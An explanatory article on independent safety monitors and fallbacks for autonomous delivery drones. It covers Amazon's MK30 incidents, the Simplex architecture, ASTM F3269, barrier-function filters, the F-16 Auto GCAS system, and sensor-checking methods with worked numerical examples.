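# Independent safety monitors and fallbacks for autonomous delivery drones

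## What does it mean for a delivery drone to be independently safe?

A delivery drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a small package, often to a customer's backyard. On services such as Amazon's Prime Air, software flies the route while people on the ground supervise. Engineers wrote some of that software as ordinary code and trained other parts, such as the part that recognises people in camera images, on data. Any of the software can make errors, and so can the sensors that feed it. Designers can add separate functions that watch for such errors, and simple manoeuvres for the drone to fall back on when one appears. Some companies and engineers call such a drone "independently" safe, but the term means little unless they specify what the drone's safety is independent of.

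### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "independently safe" came from a product launch rather than an engineering standard. Jeff Wilke, then head of Amazon's worldwide consumer business, used it to describe a new drone he unveiled at a company conference in Las Vegas in June 2019. In Amazon's *A drone program taking flight*, he contrasted it with autonomous drones that rely on communications for information about their surroundings and cannot react to the unexpected. If the mission commanded Amazon's drone into contact with an object that had not been there before, he wrote, "it will refuse to do so". *Amazon unveils flying delivery robot*, from the American Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), treated the phrase as a new term in aviation.

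Amazon repeated the promise of refusal about three years later and described competing designs as "autonomous but blind". The phrase "independently safe" is still used for the company's current model, the MK30. It appears in a footnote to *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a noise study by the consultancy ESA that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, hosts on its website. ESA supports the description there only by mentioning redundant safety features and "detect and avoid", the function that detects other aircraft and manoeuvres away from them.

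### Two kinds of independence

Six weeks after the launch, Amazon (2019) petitioned the FAA for the exemptions it needed to start deliveries with that first drone, the MK27. Amazon wrote that if the MK27 lost every communication link, it would keep clear of aircraft and obstacles and land without an operator's help, and was "independently safe in that regard". Later in the petition, Amazon used the same phrase for the drone's ability to do what an onboard pilot does by looking out of the window. In both uses, the drone is independent of people and of systems on the ground.

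In a stricter sense, a drone is independently safe if it stays safe even when its main system is wrong. The main system is the sensors, computers and software that normally fly the drone, including any learned components (software whose behaviour comes from training on data).

A drone that can operate without help from the ground is not necessarily independently safe, because without that help it depends more on its main system. Suppose a drone has lost its link and is landing by itself, as Amazon's petition describes, but its height estimate is wrong. It will carry out its automatic landing and hit the ground too fast, and no operator will be able to intervene.

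Wilke's refusal has the same problem, because the drone can only avoid contact with an object that its sensors and software have detected. Amazon told the FAA that it maps the outputs of its sensing algorithms "deterministically" to predefined safe actions. This makes the drone's response predictable once the algorithms detect an obstacle, but if the cameras miss a wire, nothing triggers a safe action and the drone keeps descending.

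The refusal is a useful check on the flight plan, because the drone's perception overrules the map when the map is out of date. Perception itself remains unchecked. Wilke described a partial solution for the delivery area, where stereo vision, which works out distance from the difference between two camera views, runs in parallel with learned software that detects people and animals. Each might catch what the other misses, but he did not explain what the drone does when they disagree.

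Monitors and fallbacks exist to provide the stricter kind of independence, and "independently safe" has only that sense from here on.

### One delivery, phase by phase

ESA needed a timed flight profile to estimate noise, and its figures for the MK30 give a good idea of how quickly things happen.

| Phase | Height above ground | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 to 115 ft | 15 s |
| Change to forward flight, climb | 115 to 279 ft | 40 s |
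| Outbound transit | 180 to 279 ft | varies with distance |
| Slowing to a hover | 200 to 140 ft | 30 s |
| Descent into the yard | 140 to 13 ft | 27 s |
| Package release | 13 ft | 4 s |
| Climb out of the yard | 13 to 197 ft | 30 s |
| Change to forward flight, climb | 197 to 377 ft | 40 s |
| Return transit | 279 to 377 ft | varies with distance |
| Slowing to a hover at base | 377 to 197 ft | 30 s |
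| Vertical landing | 197 to 0 ft | 35 s |

Mistakes made on the ground can affect the flight from launch. In the 2019 procedure, a flight assistant confirms the weight of the package and the drone's centre of gravity before take-off. If an entry is wrong, the flight software uses incorrect data to balance the drone. A motor can also stop just after launch, when the drone has little height in which to recover. Amazon tests for this by using software to stop one of the MK30's motors at different points in a flight, including right after launch.

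In transit, which Amazon says takes place between 115 and 400 feet, the hazards are other aircraft, sudden wind, loss of the cellular link or satellite navigation, and tall objects missing from the map. The MK30 cruises at about 30 metres per second, so it would reach an obstacle 150 metres ahead in about five seconds. In autumn 2025, two MK30s hit a crane outside Phoenix. According to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, Amazon's internal review found no issue with the drones or their technology, and the company added visual inspections of the landscape for cranes. Yet Wilke had said the drone would refuse to come into contact with an obstacle in its path.

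As it descends, the drone may encounter wires, clotheslines, trees, pets and people. Prime Air's guidance calls for five metres clear of people, animals and objects around the delivery point, and the drone aborts if it detects anything inside that area. However, it can fail to detect something there, or misjudge its own height, an error that matters more the lower it gets.

Releasing a package takes four seconds, long enough for a child or a dog to run into the delivery area. The space above the drone may not be clear either. On 21 February 2025, at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, Amazon staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above a hovering MK30. They were testing the MK30's "safe contingent landing", Amazon's term for an automatic landing away from base at a spot the drone has classified as clear. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation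 Investigation Final Report* (2025) lists the outcome as a collision with terrain or an object and the damage as substantial.

After the release, the drone has to climb through the same clutter. In Waco, Texas, an MK30 clipped an internet cable on the way up and then made a safe contingent landing, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. In November 2026, a customer in Huntington Woods, Michigan, watched a drone rise under a fibre-optic cable, strike it and lose a propeller. The drone crashed on the garage next door, but nobody was hurt. According to the FAA's preliminary entry, quoted in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, the aircraft also "became entangled in power lines". Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that both the FAA and the NTSB are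 investigating.

In 2019 Wilke claimed that Amazon's drones could recognise and avoid wires while descending into a yard and ascending out of it. He was speaking of an earlier model, and investigators have not yet established whether the MK30 failed to detect the Michigan cable or detected it but failed to avoid it. The two accidents also show a limitation of motor-out tests. When software stops a motor in open air, the drone is still free to manoeuvre, but a cable that takes off a propeller may still be in the way a second later.

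The drone faces the hazards of transit again on the return leg, with a partly used battery and weather that may have changed since launch. At the base, it must land on its assigned pad, close to others in use. If it cannot get back, it must find somewhere else to land, and its choice depends on the same perception system.

### A drone with a false altitude

A wrong height reading is a realistic example. In early 2025, Amazon said that dust in the Phoenix area could interfere with an altitude sensor on the MK30 and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone an inaccurate position relative to the ground. The company said that this had caused no actual safety issue and that it had voluntarily paused the fleet to make improvements. Jack Daleo of FLYING magazine noted that the two-month pause followed reports of MK30 test crashes, including rain-related crashes in December 2024.

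Suppose a drone is descending into a yard on the MK30's profile and its altitude sensor reads 15 feet too high. The software is designed to stop the descent at 13 feet, but the sensor still reads 15 feet when the drone hits the ground, so the software never triggers the stop. ESA's figures imply an average descent of about 4.7 feet per second, so the drone would hit the ground less than three seconds after passing the height where it should have stopped.

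This failure goes undetected, so the main system keeps treating its own information as correct. A dead sensor is far easier to handle because the software can detect that the readings have stopped. Here the readings keep arriving and fall smoothly as the drone descends, and each one looks plausible.

A learned component can cause the same problem without any dust or broken parts. If the drone estimates its height with a neural network trained on pictures of lawns, the network may give a wrong estimate with high confidence over a yard covered in fresh snow.

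One remedy is redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do the same job. With two identical altitude sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right. With a third, it can use the reading that at least two sensors agree on. But dust that causes an error in one sensor may well cause the same error in another, and if two of the three are wrong in the same way, the software will use the wrong reading.

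Diversity means building the redundant parts differently so that they are less likely to fail together. For example, a drone can measure its height with both a beam of light and a barometer. Dust that scatters the light should not affect the barometer much, because it measures air pressure. But air pressure changes with the weather, and a barometer cannot detect that the delivery yard is higher than the launch pad. Designers hope that the two sensors will seldom be wrong at the same moment and by the same amount.

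A monitor is a separate function that checks the main system or the aircraft's state and decides whether to intervene. In this example, it might compare the main altitude with a second estimate from different sensors and intervene when they differ by more than eight feet close to the ground. A 15-foot error would trigger it well before the last three seconds. When a monitor intervenes, a simpler action or controller, called the fallback, takes over. The drone might stop descending, climb using barometer readings and leave with the package still on board. A fallback that used the false altitude would not help. The MK30 carries a backup monitoring computer, according to DroneDJ.

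Much of what companies publish about safety covers only redundancy. Chain Store Age relays Amazon's claim that no single point of failure can make the MK30 lose control, and Amazon describes tests that disable the primary flight computer so that a backup has to fly the drone home. Such redundancy is good protection against a failed part, but a working backup computer that gets its height from the same dusty sensor as the primary will make the same mistaken descent.

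Reliability arithmetic can miss such failures too. In its 2019 petition Amazon calculated risk as follows:

Risk of a catastrophic event per mission = loss-of-control rate × lethality × population density × area of impact × non-shelter factor

The last factor accounts for people who are not under cover. The first factor depends on reliability, for which Amazon relied heavily on failure figures from its component suppliers. An altimeter that gives a wrong reading because of dust may still meet its supplier's standards, so those figures might not include the error. Amazon acknowledged that it would have to validate the reliability of the whole system in actual operations, especially that of its new onboard sensing.

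### Why a supervisor cannot be the only safeguard

Amazon's 2019 plan gave each MK27 drone its own operator, who could order it to return or land and could cancel a delivery. The operator could not force a delivery that the drone had aborted, and Amazon saw no need for the operator to control heading, speed or altitude. Amazon already planned to have each operator oversee more aircraft. Remote pilots now oversee its drones while the detect-and-avoid system "performs most of the work", according to FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*.

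Companies have a financial reason to assign more drones to each pilot. The FAA has allowed Matternet, a drone maker that has flown medical deliveries, to put one pilot in charge of 20 aircraft. DroneDJ (2023) cited a McKinsey estimate that this ratio could bring the cost of a delivery down to about $1.50 to $2. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) allowed Wing, Alphabet's drone company, up to 50 aircraft per pilot, but only in daylight, with at least one visual observer, and at a site with restricted access or few inhabitants.

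A pilot who checks 20 drones for three seconds each takes a minute to get through them all. An MK30 takes 61 seconds to descend into a yard, release the package and climb out, so nearly the whole visit can pass between two checks. The pilot would have less than three seconds to respond to the drone with the false altitude.

The supervisor mostly sees what the main system reports, so paying closer attention would not solve the problem. In Amazon's 2019 scheme, operators watched telemetry and relied on warnings to notice anything abnormal. If the main system works from a false altitude, the screen shows that altitude and no warning appears. An operator who suspected something could order a landing, but the drone would land using the same bad sensor.

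A cell tower outage or a sudden wind can also affect every drone in an area at once, leaving the one person supervising them little time for each. The FAA's conditions for Wing reflect part of this concern. The pilot had to ensure that a failure in one aircraft would not interfere with the others, and each drone needed a working "land now" function before the operation began.

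## How does a monitor take control away from the main system?

A pilot who supervises 20 drones has little chance of catching a false altitude reading in three seconds, so the drone needs an automatic way to take control away from its main system. Engineers call this run-time assurance. It uses a monitor, a switch and a fallback to limit what the main system can do in flight, so the drone can use software that nobody has been able to prove safe in advance.

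### The Simplex architecture

Many run-time assurance designs follow an architecture called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. One program is fast but too complex to prove correct, and another is slow but has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program in a compartment where it can reorder the list but cannot add, change or delete items. A short routine then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however many errors the fast program contains.

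Flight control is harder because there may be no way to check whether a steering command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether a simple, proven controller could still stabilise the aircraft after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex software that Boeing developed for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

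The simple controller helps only if it still works when the aircraft needs it. Engineers therefore have to prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it, that it always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they assume could occur. On a drone, a vision program that froze a shared processor could delay the fallback until it was too late to help.

Researchers still build on Simplex. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the in-flight safety layer for drones and other machines that use large AI models.

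### The four parts of ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International published a version of this architecture for uncrewed aircraft as F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) uses the term "complex function" for hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks. It may be a learned component or an off-the-shelf part. The standard surrounds it with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. In the example of the drone with the false altitude, the complex function is the main system, which keeps descending because its altitude sensor reads 15 feet too high.

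The input manager collects sensor data, checks it and passes on only data that the other three parts can rely on. One check uses known models of behaviour to compare separate measurements. If the height reading drops by 30 feet in one second while the measured descent rate is 5 feet per second, one of the two measurements must be wrong. A constant 15-foot error in the height reading would pass this check, so the input manager would need a second height measurement to detect it.

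The safety monitor uses the checked data to evaluate the aircraft, the complex function or both. Evaluating the aircraft is often simpler, because the monitor can check that a drone is not too low without analysing how the main system estimated its height. Designers set a trigger threshold, and when the drone crosses it, the monitor commands the switch to select the recovery function.

The switch passes on commands from one source at a time, so the motors never receive a command to descend from the main system and a command to climb from the fallback at once. Choosing the source is harder when a drone has several monitors that call for different fallbacks at the same time. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain that the safety monitor must resolve the conflict and send the switch one unambiguous choice. One way is to rank the fallbacks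 in a fixed order, as Ancel, Moore and colleagues did on a small eight-motor NASA drone in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. Landing immediately took priority over flying to an assigned landing point, which took priority over hovering.

The recovery function is the fallback itself, which generates commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state.

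The input manager, monitor, switch and fallback must all be "assured", which means that the designer has enough evidence that they meet the required level of rigour, but the complex function does not have to be. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the required level depends on the job the complex function does. If that job would normally require level A, the strictest design level in aviation, all four assured parts must reach level A.

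Engineers therefore have to prove the safety of software that is supposed to be simple, rather than that of the complicated software. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, Cofer (2020) questioned whether engineers can always make the monitor and fallback simpler than the learned component. They probably can for a geofence, a virtual boundary around the approved area, because the monitor needs little more than a position and a map. But a monitor that must confirm that a yard has no wires may need perception software as complex as the system it checks.

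Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that designers who use run-time assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller. ASTM nevertheless expects the architecture to make upgrades easier, because a manufacturer could change the complex function with fewer changes to the approval. That depends on whether the old monitor still suits the new software and whether regulators accept that fewer changes are needed.

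Designers must also check what Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage. Every condition in which the complex function will operate needs a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must develop it or prohibit flight in that condition. For example, a fallback that climbs would cover a descent into an open yard but not one beneath a cable.

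### Recoverable states

If a monitor waits until the drone breaks a limit, the fallback may be unable to save the drone. To work out how early the monitor must act, engineers describe the drone by its state, the quantities that determine how it will move next, such as position and speed.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The safe set contains only the states from which a given controller can keep the aircraft within the rules from then on. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time.

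The safe set depends on the controller. When the controller is the drone's fallback, the safe set is the set of recoverable states. This set is larger for a drone that can brake harder, and a failed motor or a strong tailwind can shrink it during a flight.

Before each command takes effect, a basic Simplex monitor predicts the drone's next state under that command. If that state is recoverable, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the fallback takes over from the current state, which is still recoverable because the monitor checked it one step earlier. A drone that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, whatever the main system commands.

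This is a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that the monitor's estimate of the drone's state is correct, that its model of the drone's motion is accurate, and that the fallback works. Hobbs and colleagues describe ways to relax the second assumption by calculating a range of possible future states, for instance under every wind up to a certain strength. The drone must then stay safe in all of them.

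Designers can calculate the recoverable set before the flight or test individual states during it. Calculating it in advance leaves the onboard computer less to do, but this is very difficult for a system with many variables, and the result often excludes states that are recoverable. To test a state in flight, the monitor simulates the fallback over the next few seconds. The drone must stay within its limits throughout the simulation and end in a state it can safely maintain, such as a hover or, for a fixed-wing aircraft, a circle. A hover only counts as safe while the battery lasts. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

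### How early must the switch come?

In a simple example, a drone flies straight towards the edge of its approved area at 30 metres per second, the MK30's cruising speed, and its fallback is to brake to a hover. Braking starts 0.5 seconds after the monitor's reading and slows the drone by 4 metres per second every second. The drone's measured position may be wrong by up to 5 metres. All of these numbers except the speed are illustrative.

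Distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error

= 30 × 0.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 4) + 5

= 15 + 112.5 + 5 = 132.5 metres

The monitor must therefore switch control about 133 metres before the boundary. If it switched at 100 metres, the drone would cross the boundary at about 15 metres per second, even if the position estimate were perfectly accurate. If it waited until the drone reached the boundary, the drone would stop about 128 metres beyond it.

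Speed has the largest effect, because braking distance grows with its square. At 15 metres per second, the drone would need only about 41 metres. At full speed, another half-second of delay adds 15 metres, and braking at 3 instead of 4 metres per second squared adds 37.5 metres. A fixed threshold of 133 metres would therefore stop slow drones much too early and a drone with a weak motor too late. ASTM allows the threshold to vary during flight.

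ASTM calls the edge of the area a "predefined bound" and counts any violation of it as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The 133-metre mark is the trigger threshold. The 2017 edition divided the delay into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to act, and the time for the fallback to begin its manoeuvre. Designers had to add up these times for each fallback and could then include a safety buffer.

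The same calculation applies to an obstacle in the drone's path. If the obstacle is 150 metres ahead, the monitor must switch to braking within about 0.6 seconds.

### Switching compared with filtering

A switch replaces the main system's command completely. In the boundary example, the drone goes straight from cruising to full braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt interventions can wear out actuators and interrupt other onboard equipment. The alternative is a filter, which changes the main system's command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft safe.

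Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which gives the safety margin for each state x. The margin is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. At each moment, the filter considers the commands that satisfy the barrier condition and selects the one closest to what the main system requested:

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

- x is the state of the drone, and u is the command.
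- f(x) describes how the state changes without any command, and g(x) describes how the command affects it. The state therefore changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u.
- ∇h(x), the gradient of h, describes how the margin responds to a small change in each part of the state. The first two terms together give the rate at which the margin is growing or shrinking.
- α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin grows. It sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

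When the drone is far from danger, α(h(x)) is large, so the filter allows the margin to shrink quickly. At the edge of the safe set, α(h(x)) is zero, so the filter allows only commands that keep the margin from shrinking.

For the drone approaching its boundary, the state consists of the distance to the boundary, d, and the speed, v. The command u is the acceleration towards the boundary, which can range from −4 to +4 metres per second squared. Leaving out the delay and the position error, the margin is the distance remaining minus the distance needed to brake, so h = d − v²/8. If the designer chooses α(h) = 0.5h, the barrier condition becomes:

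−v − vu/4 + 0.5h ≥ 0

At 30 metres per second, it gives these limits:

| Distance to boundary | Safety margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 232.5 m | 120 m | +4 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 172.5 m | 60 m | 0 m/s² (no speeding up) |
| 142.5 m | 30 m | −2 m/s² (half braking) |
| 112.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter would not affect a drone cruising at 30 metres per second until 172.5 metres. It would then slow the drone, gently at first, so the drone would reach the later distances at lower speeds than the table assumes. Under the same assumptions, a switch would do nothing until 112.5 metres and then apply full braking. A larger α would make the filter act later and more sharply.

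This smoother control generally takes more computing power than a switch, because the filter must solve an optimisation problem every time it updates the command. Designers also have to find a suitable h. Distance alone would not work as the margin, because acceleration changes distance only by first changing speed. Acceleration would therefore drop out of the condition, leaving the filter nothing to adjust. Designers must also show that, in every state they call safe, the motors can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for cases where the filter finds no such command.

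For a delivery drone, a switch to a planned manoeuvre is easier to verify, while a filter suits small corrections such as slowing near a geofence. Hobbs and colleagues say the 2021 edition of F3269 allows filters as well as switches. Neither method can correct a false state, so a filter that uses the false altitude will allow the descent.

### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

The first worked example in ASTM's appendices is ground collision avoidance. The F-16 fighter has a well-documented system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the main controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS is meant to keep pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an Air Force Research Laboratory article by Weber (2024), attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

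Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. It repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it started its fallback immediately. On the F-16, the fallback is to roll until the wings are level and pull up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. To test whether the jet is still in a recoverable state, the system compares this path with the terrain below, plus a buffer. It starts the manoeuvre when the two meet and ends it as soon as the jet is going to clear the terrain.

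The designers had to make sure that the system did not intervene too early. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated their timing and anxiety. From the results, the designers decided to count an activation as nuisance-free if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which the manoeuvre would just scrape the ground.

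The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can select smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the system off.

In testing that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor told him three times to recover, but he was still unconscious. Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

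In a 2020 NASA presentation, *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog credit the system with saving nine lives. Asia Times reported that an Air Force Safety Center spokesman put the figure at ten for the F-16. These counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, but they are strong evidence that a monitor with one simple fallback can save an aircraft whose main controller has stopped working altogether.

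Hook and Skoog describe how NASA adapted the fighter technology for small drones, and how this work led to the ASTM standard. A delivery drone is a harder case in some respects. Mountains don't move, but a crane may appear overnight and a cable may never be mapped. A delivery drone also descends close to the ground on every trip, whereas Auto GCAS is inactive during landings. False alarms matter even without a pilot to be annoyed by them, because one might make the drone land somewhere less safe than its destination.

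### Handing control back

Once the fallback has made the drone safe, the monitor must either return control to the main system or leave the fallback in charge. Returning control immediately can cause rapid switching between the two, which engineers call "chattering". For example, when the fallback brakes the drone to a hover at a geofence, the monitor no longer detects a danger. If the main system then regains control and still has a waypoint on the other side, it accelerates towards the boundary again, the monitor intervenes, and the cycle repeats.

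One remedy is to latch the fallback, so that it keeps control until the drone meets a separate condition for release. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the jet's path is clear of the ground. Another remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. If the fallback takes control 133 metres from a boundary, it might return control only when the drone is 200 metres away and heading in another direction. Designers can also require a minimum time under the fallback, or a person's approval, before the main system regains control.

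In NASA's small-drone tests, Ancel and colleagues let the drone resume its flight plan only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation and velocity and a valid set of waypoints, and the pilot gave permission through the throttle setting. The system issued commands to the autopilot on 54 flights, on a range with virtual buildings and crowds. After each intervention, the pilot flew the drone past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight, so the tests demonstrated automatic takeover much more fully than automatic return to the flight plan.

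Gradual interventions can make it less risky to return control to the main system. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace tested a neural network that used camera images to help steer an aircraft along runways and taxiways. They deliberately trained one version only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. Monitors could slow or stop the aircraft when it seemed likely to stray too far from the centre line. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network more time to improve its estimate. Another monitor checked whether the current images resembled the training data, which helped determine when the system could recover from an intervention.

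Some fallbacks prevent the monitor from returning control to the main system. A drone cannot resume its delivery after opening a parachute, and the 2017 edition of F3269 distinguished such "terminal" recoveries from temporary ones. It also treated repeated activations during a single mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. A designer could therefore have the monitor count its interventions and, after the second or third, leave the fallback in control until the drone lands.

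## Which sensor and computer failures can a separate monitor notice?

The run-time assurance guarantee holds only while the monitor has a correct estimate of the drone's state. That estimate comes from sensors and computers that can fail, so designers also add checks on them. Each check compares a signal with something that should match it, such as a clock, a second computer, a second sensor or a prediction from physics. A check can't detect a failure that changes both sides of the comparison in the same way.

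### Watchdog timers

The simplest check is a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down unless the flight software keeps resetting it. Ideally, it has its own circuit. Software that has crashed or become stuck in a loop stops sending resets. When the counter reaches zero, the watchdog restarts the computer or passes control to another one.

If the watchdog allows 100 milliseconds between resets, a drone cruising at 30 metres per second flies 3 metres before the counter runs out, which is usually tolerable. Restarting the computer is a bigger problem, because it may take several seconds and a hovering drone can tumble in less than a second. In flight, a watchdog therefore needs a second computer that is already running.

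Designers also have to choose which part of the software sends the resets. If a small background routine sends them, they will continue after the navigation program has frozen. One remedy is to send each reset only after every important program has signaled that it is running.

A watchdog timer only checks that the software runs on time. A computer that calculates the wrong altitude on schedule still resets the timer, so the watchdog doesn't detect the error.

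### Comparing two computers

A second computer allows a monitor to check results as well as timing. Both computers receive the same inputs and run the same calculation, and a comparator checks that their outputs match. If a damaged memory chip changes a number in one computer, the outputs differ. The comparator must allow small differences because the computers do not read the sensors at exactly the same instant. It usually waits until a mismatch has lasted several cycles before reporting a fault.

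As with two altitude sensors, the comparator cannot identify which computer is wrong. In a common solution, one computer commands the motors while the other checks it. If they disagree for too long, both lose control and a backup takes over.

Comparing the outputs of two computers running the same program works well against random hardware faults, which rarely affect both computers in the same way at the same time. It does not detect programming errors, because both computers make the same mistake. Programs written by different teams may avoid some of these errors, but they cost much more to develop and test.

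Anything the two computers share can also defeat the comparison. Amazon says its engineers looked for such weaknesses in the MK30, and gives the example of a component and its backup that draw power from the same source. A shared sensor is a less obvious weakness, because if it fails, both computers keep working and their results contain the same error.

### Comparing a sensor with a motion model

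A drone's speed and acceleration are limited, so software can use its recent motion to predict what each sensor should read next. Engineers call the gap between the prediction and the measurement the residual. An MK30 descending into a yard loses about 1.4 metres of height per second. Suppose it measures height with lidar, which times reflected pulses of light, and takes ten readings a second. Each reading should be about 14 centimetres lower than the last. If the reading drops from 66 metres to zero in one step, the drone would have to be falling at 660 metres per second, nearly twice the speed of sound. The monitor can reject that reading without a second altitude sensor.

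A false zero that persists is harder to handle. A prediction based on accelerometers becomes less accurate with every second, so some navigation programs ignore a strange reading briefly and then reset their estimate to match it. That may be reasonable for navigation, but it is dangerous if the same program can stop the motors as soon as the estimated height is zero.

Slow errors are more likely to pass the check. If an altitude reading drifts by 5 centimetres per second, no single step looks unusual, but the error reaches 3 metres after a minute. The prediction offers little protection if the software keeps correcting it with the drifting sensor.

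A motion model can also help show whether a drone has landed. An accelerometer alone is a poor guide because it gives the same reading in a steady hover as on the ground. Thrust is more informative because a hovering drone needs enough thrust to carry its whole weight and a landed drone does not. Software can reduce thrust slightly and check whether the drone sinks. If the drone sinks, it is still in the air, whatever the altitude sensor reads.

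### Satellite-navigation integrity checks

A satellite-navigation receiver needs to measure its distance from four satellites to calculate its three position coordinates and the error in its own clock. A fifth satellite provides a check, because its measured distance should fit the position calculated from the other four. With a sixth, the receiver can usually identify the satellite giving a bad measurement and ignore it. Engineers call this method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

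The receiver also calculates a protection level, a limit that the position error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. The drone compares this with an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate in its current task. A vertical protection level of 20 metres might be acceptable in transit at a height of 80 metres, but it would be too large for stopping a descent 4 metres above a lawn. In that case, the drone should stop relying on satellite height for the descent, even though the height may be correct.

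Basic RAIM, the receiver's check that its satellite measurements agree, assumes that only one measurement is wrong at a time. Near buildings, reflections can delay several signals at once. A spoofing transmitter, which imitates the satellites, can produce a complete set of measurements that agree on a false position. These pass the receiver's check, although a comparison with the drone's motion sensors might reveal a sudden jump. Satellite height also has to be combined with a terrain map to give the drone's height above a yard, and RAIM does not check the map.

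### Voting among sensors

With three sensors, software can use the middle reading. If they show 66, 65 and 0 metres, it uses 65 and ignores the false zero. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the drone has landed, it can use the majority answer.

A vote among three sensors can fail when two share an error. It also becomes weaker after the first fault, because the software then has only two sensors left and cannot determine which is correct if they disagree. Spare navigation equipment therefore does not guarantee safety. In June 2017, a US Air Force RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, crashed in California because of problems with one of its navigation devices. According to Defense Daily's *Report Faulty Navigational Data Caused 2017 Global Hawk Crash*, the faulty device caused the aircraft to exceed the speeds its structure could withstand.

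### A worked altitude check

Suppose a drone measures its height with a lidar that has a standard error of 0.5 metres and a barometer that has a standard error of 1.5 metres. A standard error describes the typical size of a sensor's random errors. The two sensors will never agree exactly, so the monitor needs to know how large a difference is normal. If their errors are independent, the variances, which are the squares of the standard errors, add up:

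Standard error of the difference = √(0.5² + 1.5²) = √2.5 ≈ 1.6 metres

Suppose the lidar reads zero while the drone is 66 metres up. The barometer still reads about 66 metres, so the two readings differ by about 42 times the standard error of their difference. Random noise would practically never produce a difference that large, and almost any sensible threshold would detect it.

The 15-foot error from the earlier yard example is much harder to detect. It is 4.6 metres, less than three standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the choice of threshold has these effects on a single comparison:

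| Alarm threshold | False alarms with healthy sensors | Chance of detecting a 15-foot error | Chance of detecting a false zero at 66 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m (8 ft) | 1 in 8 | 91% | practically 100% |
| 4.7 m | 1 in 370 | 46% | practically 100% |
| 7.9 m | 1 in 1.7 million | 2% | practically 100% |

At ten independent comparisons a second, the 8-foot threshold would cause more than one false alarm every second. The 4.7-metre threshold would cause about one every 37 seconds, and the 7.9-metre one about one every two days of flying. A monitor that intervenes at 8 feet therefore needs better sensors than these or a way to reduce the noise.

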